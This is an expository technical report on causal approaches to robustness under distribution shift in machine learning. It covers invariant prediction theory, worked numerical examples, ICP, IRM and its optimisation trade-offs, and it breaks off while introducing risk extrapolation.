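# Does causal reasoning make machine learning more robust? The theory, the optimisation trade-offs, and the evidence on accuracy and diversity

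## Distribution shift, shortcuts and the causal proposal

A machine-learning model predicts a quantity, called the label, from inputs called features. Models often lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from the data they were trained on, a difference known as distribution shift. One proposed remedy is to base predictions on the causes of the label. The argument is that a cause keeps working in the same way when other conditions change, so predictions based on it should stay accurate. The idea comes from the econometrics of the 1940s. Since the 2010s, researchers have used it to prove theorems and develop a family of training methods, but they continue to dispute whether those methods beat ordinary training.

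### Cows on grass and cows on beaches

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, also taken by the water, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

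The usual explanation is that cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model can classify most of its training pictures correctly by detecting the grass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. In this report, a shortcut is an input that predicts the label in training through a relation that can change or reverse elsewhere. Many papers call this a "spurious feature".

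Beery and colleagues offered the three photographs as an anecdote, and they prove little about how ClarifAI's model works. Their measurements came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other pictures from those locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these errors to 8% and 20%. The background therefore mattered a good deal, but it can't explain the whole increase at new locations, since the error still more than doubled with most of the background removed. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these data with pictures from the African savanna to study shift between continents.

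In this experiment, each camera location is an environment, meaning a source or setting of data with its own distribution (many papers say "domain"). A hospital, a state or a year can also be an environment. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the training environments, here 81% for the uncropped pictures. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy in an environment not used in training, here 59%. The shift gap is out-of-distribution accuracy minus in-distribution accuracy, here −22 percentage points.

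Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and picks the predictor with the lowest average error. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with pooling through a thought experiment about cows. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, but shuffling the two collections together removes that information. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps data from different environments (here, countries) separate and penalises features for which the best classifier differs between environments.

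Arjovsky (2019) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that with unlimited data ERM would learn to recognise cows by their shape rather than by the grass, because shape predicts the label perfectly and grass only nine times in ten. The classifier's reliance on grass therefore depends on finite data and on networks with more parameters than examples. In other problems the shortcut is the better predictor in every training environment, so more data of the same kind does not help.

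### A cause, a label and an effect

A small model of the second sort of problem needs some notation. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, noiseᵢ)

The sign ":=" marks a direction, since changing a cause changes its effect but not the reverse. An intervention is a change to one or more of the equations. A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant, as when an experimenter sets a dose. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise. Magliacane (2026), in *Causality-inspired ML/RL*, a lecture at Saarland University, treats distribution shifts in general as soft interventions, including shifts that no one caused deliberately.

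The diagram that the rest of the subject keeps coming back to has three variables:

**X₁ → Y → X₂**

Y is the label, X₁ a cause of it and X₂ an effect of it. One might think of a smoking habit, lung disease and a cough. Arjovsky's thesis gives the diagram these equations, where each N is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1:

- X₁ := N₁
- Y := X₁ + N₂
- X₂ := β·Y + N₃

Only β differs between environments. The training data come from two environments, with β = 10 and β = 20. In both, X₂ is close to a scaled-up copy of Y, while X₁ contains no information about the noise N₂. ERM on equal amounts of data from each environment gives the predictor 0.18·X₁ + 0.054·X₂. Most of the predicted value comes from X₂. The table gives the mean squared error, calculated from the equations, for this predictor and for the one that uses only the cause.

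| Environment | ERM, both features | Cause only (Y predicted as X₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Training average (β = 10 and 20) | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| β = 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| β = 0 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| β = −10 | 4.23 | 1.00 |
| β = −200 | 277 | 1.00 |

The proposal is attractive because the error in the right-hand column does not change with the environment. X₁ alone gives an invariant predictor, one built on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration. But in the first row, ignoring X₂ makes the error more than five times as large. ERM still has the lower error after a shift if β stays between about 3.8 and 29.6. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the general point that a small shift may not be enough to remove the advantage of a predictor that uses shortcuts.

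X₁ is a causal feature, meaning an input that influences the quantity to be predicted, and X₂ is an anti-causal feature, meaning an input that is an effect of that quantity. Anti-causal prediction is very common. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, claim that most machine-learning tasks are anti-causal.

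An animal in a photograph has horns and a cow's outline because it is a cow, so the label causes these features rather than the reverse. The grass is there because of where farmers graze their herds and where people take photographs. An image classifier therefore can't literally "use the causes" of the label, and in practice researchers look for features with a stable relation to it, such as shape. This is one reason why the literature often uses "causal" and "invariant" interchangeably, although they are different properties.

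Predicting a cause from its effect can also go wrong when the mechanism linking them hasn't changed. Suppose that a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, everywhere. A patient with the symptom has an 89% chance of having the disease in a clinic where half the patients have it, but a 47% chance where one patient in ten does. The chances differ because, by Bayes' rule, the probability of the cause given the effect depends on how common the cause is.

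Concept shift is a change between environments in how the label depends on the inputs. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) separates it from covariate shift (the distribution of the inputs changes), label shift (the distribution of the labels changes) and conditional shift (the distribution of the inputs for a given label changes). Reweighting the data or aligning the representations can often partly correct those three. Concept shift is harder, and neither standard transfer learning nor conventional adaptation is guaranteed to work under it. The categories can overlap. The two clinics differ only in how common the disease is, which is label shift, but this also changes how likely a patient with the symptom is to have the disease, which is concept shift.

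Causal features can also suffer concept shift when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the label. For example, a drug may help every patient equally, but the records may omit how ill each patient was. Patients on the drug will die more often than others in a hospital that saves it for the worst cases, and less often in a hospital that gives it mainly to mild cases. A model that uses the drug to predict survival will fail to transfer between the two, even though the drug causes survival in both. Machlanski and colleagues think that in practice people can rarely claim to have recorded all the causes of a label. Magliacane concludes that using the causal parents is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. On her account, transfer depends on whether the environment provides any further information about the label once the features are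 known.

### The proposal and its origins

The causal proposal is that a system consists of separate mechanisms, that changing one usually leaves the others unchanged, and that a model built on the mechanism behind the label should therefore transfer. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with weather stations. The joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between Austria and Switzerland because their stations are at different altitudes. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries, because the same physics produces it. Predicting altitude from temperature is not stable in this way, because the answer depends on how many high stations each country has. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesise, without a theorem to support it, that small shifts tend to affect only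 a few mechanisms at a time.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, made the idea statistically testable. Given all its direct causes, the label's distribution stays the same under any intervention on the other variables, as long as the label itself is not intervened on. The proof and its conditions are covered under the theory. They reasoned backwards from this invariance, looking for sets of variables whose relation to the label holds across environments and using those sets to find its causes.

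The older name for this stability is autonomy. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) credited the term, and much of the thinking, to a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch. Haavelmo used the example of a car whose speed is tested on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield an accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, good enough to drive by. This relation has little autonomy because it would fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, whereas the laws of friction have a great deal. According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, many economists regard Haavelmo's work as the founding document of modern econometrics but disagree about what it means. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later built autonomy into his theory of causal graphs. Schölkopf, Peters and their co-workers brought it into machine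 learning, and Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend it to neural networks that work from raw pixels.

Haavelmo also distinguished a relation's autonomy, or how well it would hold under possible changes to a system, from its persistence, or how well it holds under the changes that actually happen. This distinction bears on nearly all the evidence. A relation with very little autonomy can persist for decades if nothing it depends on changes. Machlanski and colleagues similarly say that, in machine learning, a non-causal relation is unlikely to hold in every possible environment but may well hold in the few that a study includes.

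### Three meanings of "diversity"

Papers on causality and robustness use "diversity" for three unrelated things. One is variety among the training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that IRM assumes shortcuts vary in strength between training environments while the useful relations stay constant. If cows stood on grass in exactly 90% of the pictures from each of two countries, comparing the countries would not reveal that grass was a shortcut.

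Hypothesis diversity is how much models that fit the same data differ in their predictions on other data. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which the training pictures show stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which are smaller, only at the top left or bottom right. A model can tell the two apart by shape, location or number of white pixels, and no test on similar pictures can reveal which rule it follows. Their small network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

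Output diversity is how much a generative model's outputs vary for the same request, for instance whether ten requests for a short story produce different stories or the same one each time. The argument from stable mechanisms concerns whether predictions stay accurate under distribution shift. It gives no direct reason to expect more varied outputs, so the claim that causal reasoning increases diversity needs separate evidence.

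A "causal language model" predicts each word, or piece of a word, only from those before it. "Causal" here refers to left-to-right order, not to cause and effect.

### What the evidence could show

A proof can establish that a causal predictor is the safest choice under stated assumptions, but not whether any real hospital or photo collection meets them. In controlled experiments, the researcher makes the assumptions hold by planting the shortcut and deciding when it stops working. Success therefore shows that a method can work when its conditions hold, but gives little evidence of how often they do. Comparisons on public benchmarks give better evidence on that question, but a poor result is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the causal idea, one training method, or a benchmark whose shortcuts never fail.

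The most direct test uses real tabular data, with named columns such as age or income. Researchers sort the columns into causes and the rest, train a model on each set, and compare the results, which are only as reliable as the sorting. Counterfactual examples are training examples edited to show what they would have been had one factor been different, such as a film review rewritten so that only the verdict changes. If they help, the reason may be the causal edit or simply more varied data, and a control group of other edits is needed to distinguish the two. Output diversity has to be measured by the spread of the outputs themselves, since accuracy does not measure it. Clinical use provides shifts that nobody designed, in the sort of setting where causal reasoning is supposed to help. But when a model continues to perform well at a new hospital, there is seldom a similar non-causal model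 in use there for comparison.

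## What the theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

The main theorem behind the causal proposal is that no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the one built on the direct causes of the label Y. It assumes that the data include all of those causes and that a new environment may change anything except the mechanism that produces Y. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version of this for any set of features whose relation to Y stays fixed. In his lecture slides *Causality in a wide sense*, the statistician Peter Bühlmann gives the causal version, in which the causal coefficients minimise the largest error over arbitrarily strong perturbations that do not act directly on Y. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, also treats causality as a kind of robustness.

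### Why the causes are the safest choice

The argument is short. Write the label as

Y := f(causes) + e

where the noise e has variance σ² and is independent of the causes. A change elsewhere in the system can alter the distribution of the causes, or of anything Y affects, but it leaves f and e alone. The predictor f(causes) therefore misses by exactly e in every permitted environment, and its mean squared error is always σ².

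In one permitted environment, an intervention has replaced every feature except the causes of Y with random noise. Those features then add no information about Y beyond what the causes provide, so no predictor can have an error below σ² there. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case error of at least σ². The causal predictor's worst-case error is exactly σ², so no predictor has a lower one.

The result so far allows ties between predictors. Allowing arbitrarily strong disturbances rules them out, at least in a linear model. If a predictor puts any weight on an effect of Y, a disturbance to that effect shifts the prediction in proportion to the weight, so the error grows without limit as the disturbance grows.

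Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that some set of features has a stable relation to Y across the training environments, and that the same relation holds in the new environment. A researcher can test the first assumption with the training data, but not the second. They call the second a strong assumption, but believe that no non-trivial result about unseen environments is possible without one like it. Their main analysis also assumes that the relation is linear, though they prove a nonlinear version of the theorem.

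Causal knowledge gives us a reason to believe the part we can't test, because the direct causes of Y satisfy both assumptions as long as nothing intervenes on Y itself. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a hospital starts diagnosing a disease by a new criterion, because that changes how the label is determined. It also fails if an important cause is missing from the records and its distribution changes, or if a hidden confounder makes e depend on the recorded causes.

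### Losing under every moderate shift

The three-variable diagram X₁ → Y → X₂ shows how little the theorem promises about ordinary shifts. This time the strength of the link from Y to X₂ stays fixed, and only the noise in X₂ changes:

- X₁ has variance 1
- Y := X₁ + e, where e has variance 1
- X₂ := Y + n, where n has variance v

All the noise terms are independent and have mean 0. Suppose v = 0.25 in training. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals e + n, and the best linear estimate of e is a fraction 1/(1 + v) = 0.8 of that difference. The best linear predictor in training is therefore X₁ + 0.8(X₂ − X₁), or 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂. It misses Y by 0.2e − 0.8n, so its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64v, which is 0.2 in training. The causal predictor, X₁ alone, has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment.

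| Noise variance v in the new environment | Predictor trained at v = 0.25 | Cause only | Best predictor for that v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no shift) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 6.44 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 64.04 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The cause predicts Y better only when v exceeds 1.5, six times its training value, so a predictor that is optimal in the worst case can still do worse under every moderate shift. In general, the break-even point is 1 plus twice the training value of v. Even if X₂ had been almost noiseless in training, the cause would predict better only once the noise in X₂ exceeded the noise in Y's own mechanism.

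The last column makes the causal predictor look even worse. X₂ always contains some information about Y, so someone who knew v could predict Y better than the causal predictor does in every environment. The causal predictor is the best choice only for someone who must choose a predictor before knowing v and can't put any limit on it.

Any limit on v changes which predictor has the lowest worst-case error. If v cannot exceed a maximum V, the best predictor gives X₂ a weight of 1/(1 + V) and X₁ the rest. Its worst-case error is V/(1 + V), which is always below 1. With V = 9, for example, it gives X₂ a weight of 0.1 and has a worst-case error of 0.9. Bühlmann's slides also consider smaller classes of perturbation like this one, for which the causal coefficients are no longer the target. Anchor regression, a method that gives up some training accuracy for protection against shifts of limited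 size, comes from this line of work. The review *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) presents causality as the solution to one risk-minimisation problem, with a corresponding notion of robustness.

The causal predictor can also do better on average, under a further assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a case in which X₂ equals γ·Y plus noise, and each environment draws its own γ at random. If γ averages zero, the causal predictor's average error on new environments is never higher than that of a predictor trained on the pooled data. Positive and negative values of γ offset each other across environments, so putting weight on X₂ adds variance and brings no benefit on average. If γ has a non-zero average, their proof requires the variance of γ to be large enough. This second case seems closer to most real shortcuts, since an environment where grass is evidence against a cow,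 for instance, would be unusual.

### Effects that are safe to keep

The theorem treats every feature other than the causes as something that might change. When some of them can't, the causal predictor leaves out features it could safely use. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with ten binary causes. The label is 1 when an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden variable flips it in 20% of cases. A feature W records the hidden variable almost perfectly in two training environments, but no better than chance in the target environment. Another feature, Z, is an effect of the label. In every environment, it copies the label 90% of the time and copies W otherwise.

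| Features used | First training environment | Second training environment | Target environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor is stable, as the theory guarantees, but its error is at least four times that of a predictor that uses no causes. Z works because the mechanism that generates it happens not to change. Nothing in the two training environments indicates that W will fail in the target and Z won't, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

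*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) identifies the best invariant set of features when there are no hidden confounders and the modeller knows both the causal graph and which mechanisms change. This set contains every feature except the effects of Y whose mechanisms change and anything downstream of those effects. With hidden confounders, there may be no single best set, and for d features there can be as many as 2 to the power d/4 candidates.

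They illustrate the rule with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. All the noise terms have variance 1, and each symptom equals Y plus noise. In the new population, the averages of both causes shift by t, and X₃ shifts by an extra t in addition to the shift it receives through Y. The mechanism of X₄ does not change. A model that uses only the two causes has an error of 1 for every t, and adding X₄ reduces the error to 0.5 for every t. The model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, so it is the best of the three when t is below about 1.22, and it beats the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.45.

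### Invariant causal prediction

Everything so far supposes that someone already knows the causes. The method by which Peters and his co-authors work back from stability to causes is called invariant causal prediction, or ICP. Given data from several environments, it has four steps:

1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, regress Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the relation is the same in every environment, for instance whether the regression coefficients and the variance of the errors match.
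3. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
4. Output the features that appear in every remaining subset.

The diagram X₁ → Y → X₂ has only four subsets of predictors, so the whole procedure fits in a table. Suppose there are two training environments and unlimited data. In the first environment, X₁ has variance 1 and v is 0.25. The columns show three ways the second environment might differ.

| Subset | v rises to 1 | Variance of X₁ rises to 4 | Both change |
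|---|---|---|---|
| None | stable | unstable | unstable |
| X₁ | stable | stable | stable |
| X₂ | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| X₁ and X₂ | unstable | stable | unstable |
| **Output of ICP** | **nothing** | **X₁** | **X₁** |

In the first column, changing the noise in X₂ does not change the distribution of Y, so the empty subset passes and the output is empty. The data rule out X₂ as a cause but don't establish X₁ as one. In the middle column, the full set of features also passes, because the mechanisms of Y and X₂ are the same in both environments.

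Peters and colleagues prove that, with tests at the 5% level, the probability that the output includes anything that isn't a cause is at most 5%. The true set of causes is one of the subsets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the true set is accepted, the output contains only causes, because it is the intersection of all accepted subsets. Mistakes about other subsets can't then add a non-cause, so the many other tests don't require a correction.

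The procedure can satisfy the guarantee without finding all the causes. Even an empty output satisfies it, and with a single environment the output is empty almost by definition. Peters and colleagues show that the procedure can recover every cause if there is a separate intervention on each feature that moves it away from its usual mean. In some graphs, one intervention on the right cause is enough. Kostin and colleagues report that in practice the output is often empty or contains only a few of the causes, for example because the environments are too similar or a hidden confounder affects Y.

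Computation is the other difficulty. With p features there are 2ᵖ subsets to test, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. The search can stop early if the empty subset passes, or if two accepted subsets have no features in common, since the output is then certain to be empty. If the output is not empty, the search must test every subset. Assuming a maximum number of causes reduces the work. With 100 features and at most five causes, about 79 million subsets remain. An ordinary regression method can also screen out irrelevant features first. Cutting 100 features to 20 would leave about 22,000 subsets of five or fewer, but the screening may discard a cause, and the error probability in the guarantee doubles from 5% to 10%.

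An incomplete list of causes is also a poor basis for prediction. If the two training populations in the skin-cancer model differ only in the first cause, ICP outputs that cause alone. A model built on it cannot adjust for a shift in the second cause in the target population, so its error grows without limit. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, who want good predictions rather than a list of causes, therefore search the same subsets but keep the stable one with the lowest validation error. In the middle column of the table, their method would choose X₁ and X₂ together, with an error of 0.2 instead of 1. This choice is better if v stays near 0.25 in the next environment, which is again their untestable assumption, but worse if v rises above 1.5.

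### What a robust agent must have learned

The worst-case theorem derives robustness from causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result in the opposite direction in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showing that any agent that performs well enough under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its training method.

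Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. A classifier is an agent in this sense, and its prediction is the decision. Regret is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best achievable. The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding a constant to it. In a mixture, each of several interventions happens with some probability.

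If the agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its decisions determine the full causal graph over the variables that affect the payoff and all of those variables' probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximation whose error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Take a doctor who must decide whether to treat without seeing any test results. On average, treating gains a under intervention A and loses b under intervention B. If A happens with probability p and B otherwise, an optimal doctor treats whenever p·a exceeds (1 − p)·b. If the decision changes at p = 0.25, b must be a third of a. Each change therefore gives a ratio between the consequences of two interventions, and because the payoff function is known, enough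 of these ratios determine the probabilities behind them. Richens and Everitt tested the method in simulation on 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables. They recovered the causal model from the agent's decisions and measured how the model's accuracy depended on the agent's regret.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. Classification and regression qualify, but a robot that moves objects around does not.
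- The best decision must depend on the environment. Otherwise an agent could be robust by always doing the same thing.
- The agent must do well under mixtures of interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe.
- The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, leaving out finely tuned ones in which a variable affects the payoff without ever changing its average.

Richens and Everitt expected that the first assumption could be removed. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does this.

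The third assumption is the most demanding. No benchmark comes close to testing a model under every mixture of interventions on every variable, so good results on a handful of new hospitals or camera locations are not enough for the theorem to apply. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts will have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. An agent has "learned" a causal model here only in the sense that someone who could query its decisions under every shift could work the model out. The theorem does not show that a neural network stores anything resembling a causal graph.

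It also does not recommend a training method. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean that training on a simple reward is enough to learn one. If the training data are compatible with two different causal models, no method can tell which is right without further data or assumptions. Their example is an ordinary classification problem with one feature and one label. With unlimited data from a single environment, a learner can identify the joint distribution of the two, but generally not which causes the other. It would need to know the causal direction to cope with interventions on either, so its transfer problem includes a causal discovery problem.

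The theorem is not an argument for discarding anti-causal features, because in the main setting of the proof the agent knows which shift has happened. In the X₁, X₂ problem, such an agent would know v and adjust the weight on X₂ accordingly, which gives the errors in the last column of the first table rather than the constant error of 1. An agent with a causal model of the whole system can work out when a symptom is still informative, but a rule that permits only causes would exclude the symptom even then.

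### When the data cannot settle what is stable

A modeller may know part of the causal graph, and may know that certain mechanisms could differ in the new environment but not how. The data then don't determine a predictor's error in that environment. Jalaldoust and colleagues propose calculating the upper limit of this error by finding the predictor's worst case among all structural causal models that reproduce the training data and respect the assumed graph. They call this problem partial transportability.

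When the variables are discrete, the search over all possible models can be reduced to a finite problem. Suppose Y depends on a single binary feature X. For any one individual, the mechanism must act as one of four functions: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. We don't know how common each function is, or how this varies with X when X and Y have a hidden common cause. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of a function and a value of X, therefore describe the whole system. The training data constrain these probabilities, as does each assumption that a mechanism is the same in two environments. Maximising the error subject to those constraints gives the worst case.

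The number of possible functions for Y grows very fast, from 256 with three binary causes to 2^1,024 with ten. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore also represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search by gradient methods. They build on this search with a training procedure that looks for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error.

For most applications, this guarantee is more realistic than the original theorem's, since it doesn't need anyone to have identified an invariant predictor. It still needs someone who knows the subject to supply a causal graph and specify which mechanisms may change. If either is wrong, the bound can be wrong too. More data from the same training environments would not remove the uncertainty about the target, which comes from what could change there and not from small samples.

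### A few labelled examples from the new environment

A hospital that adopts a model usually has some labelled records of its own, and Kostin and colleagues study whether causal knowledge still helps in that case. The hospital could ignore the outside data and fit a model to its own n records. For linear regression with d features, the excess error (error above that of the best linear model for the target) is then of the order of d/n. Alternatively, the hospital could use its records to choose from a list of models that others have trained on plentiful outside data, each with a different subset of features. Causal knowledge determines which models are on the list.

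The number of labelled examples needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the next. With enough outside data and a small enough difference between the two populations' features, about 1/Δ labelled examples are enough to match the better of two good candidates. With more candidates, the number grows only with the logarithm of how many remain after an initial screening. There is also a minimum number of examples, roughly proportional to the number of features d, which does not rise when a lower target error is required. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an excess error of 0.01 with 50 features would take about 5,000 local examples without outside help, but could take closer to 50 with a good candidate and wide margins.

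Their procedure splits the local records in two. It fits an ordinary model to the first half and discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidates survive, it returns the local model, so a bad list of candidates does little harm. Otherwise, it uses the second half to form a weighted average of the surviving candidates, drops those far from the average, and repeats until no more are dropped.

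Kostin and colleagues also prove that the 1/Δ requirement is unavoidable. With fewer examples than that, every algorithm has some problem on which it incurs an excess error of the order of Δ with a fixed probability, even with unlimited outside data. A smaller margin therefore makes the better candidate harder to identify, but a wrong choice also adds less error. In the X₁, X₂ example, the two candidates have errors of 0.68 and 1 at v = 1, a margin of 0.32. At v = 1.4 the margin is only 0.064, and choosing correctly takes about five times as many labels. At v = 10 it is 5.44, and a handful of examples would show that the predictor that relies on X₂ is worse.

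Large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environment has changed a lot, which agrees with the worst-case theorem. Under a small shift, the same procedure selects the model with all the features. The proofs don't depend on how the candidates were chosen, so a guessed list would have the same guarantee if it contained a good candidate. Causal knowledge gives a reason to expect a good candidate on a short list.

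Kostin and colleagues give two explanations for why ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict the label poorly in the target environment. The first problem affects any method that tries to learn invariance from data, including IRM, which learns the same predictor as ordinary training in their skin-cancer example.

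## Training for invariance and what it costs

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of named columns, so it is of little use for photographs, where no single pixel causes the label and there are far too many subsets to test. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid both problems by learning the features during training, which turns the search for stable relations into an optimisation problem. However, the model loses some in-distribution accuracy, the optimisation is hard, and someone has to decide how strongly to enforce invariance without seeing the environments where it will matter.

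### The two-level problem

An IRM model has two parts. A representation Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w having the lowest Rᵉ of any classifier on top of Φ, in every training environment e.

The first line is ordinary training, and the second adds the causal idea. If Φ has discarded the shortcuts, the same classifier should be the best one in every environment, so refitting it only to photographs from one country would not make it more accurate there.

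Each constraint contains its own training problem. Checking a single candidate Φ means training a classifier to its optimum in every environment, and Φ changes at each step of the outer training. This is impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty.

Their first candidate was the squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. It works badly even in the X₁ → Y → X₂ example. Suppose Φ outputs X₁ and c·X₂, and w gives them weights of 1 and 0. When the noise variance v in X₂ is 0.25, the best classifier has weights of 0.2 and 0.8/c, so the squared distance is 0.64 + 0.64/c². This is 1.28 at c = 1 and 64.64 at c = 0.1, and it drops to 0 only at c = 0, where Φ removes X₂. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it would move c away from 0, the right answer.

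The gradient of the error with respect to w works better. It is zero when w is the best classifier, and in this example its square is proportional to c², which falls smoothly to its minimum at c = 0. One loophole remains. Dividing Φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty much smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing w in advance, and they proved that for linear models the single number 1 is a sufficient choice. The result is IRMv1:

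minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a dummy classifier that multiplies it. If multiplying all the predictions by 1.1 or 0.9 would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero, which adds a penalty. The number λ sets the size of that penalty relative to the error.

### The penalty in the X₁, X₂ example

Take two training environments with v = 0.25 and v = 1, and a predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂. Writing s for a + b, the gradient in an environment with noise variance v is

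−2·[ s(1 − s) + b(1 − b) − b²v ].

The predictor 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ is best for the first environment, so its gradient there is 0. In the second environment its gradient is 0.96, which squares to 0.9216. The predictor X₁ has a gradient of 0 in both environments.

| Predictor | Sum of errors | Squared gradients | IRMv1 objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ | 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.88 | 0 and 0.9216 | 0.88 + 0.9216λ |
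| X₁ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Between these two candidates, the causal predictor wins once λ exceeds about 1.22.

No predictor that uses X₂ can have a zero penalty in both environments. The bracket would have to equal zero for both values of v, and subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.75·b² = 0, so b must be 0. The equations then reduce to a(1 − a) = 0, so a is either 1 or 0. The predictor with a = 0 always predicts 0 and also has no penalty, but its errors sum to 4, so the error term rules it out.

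For any finite λ, however, IRMv1 produces a compromise between the causal predictor and the ordinary one. The table gives the predictor that minimises the objective for several values of λ, with its average training error and its error in three new environments.

| λ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Training error | v = 1.5 | v = 4 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 1.66 | 38.0 |
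| 1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.36 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 3.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.64 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first of the three drawbacks is higher training error, which rises from 0.38 to 1.00 in the table. A better optimiser could not avoid this, because X₂ helps to predict Y in the training environments. The weight on X₂ also falls slowly, and in the lower rows multiplying λ by ten only about halves it. The penalty is almost flat near the causal solution because a small weight on X₂ changes the gradient by a similar amount in both environments, and a slightly larger total weight cancels most of that change.

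### Risk extrapolation and anchor regression

Risk extrapolation (REx), introduced by Krueger and colleagues, compares the errors directly, without a gradient with respect to a dummy classifier. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) explain in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that REx relies on the average error being linear in the data distribution. A weighted sum of the errors in two environments is therefore the error in a mixture of them. REx also allows negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1.

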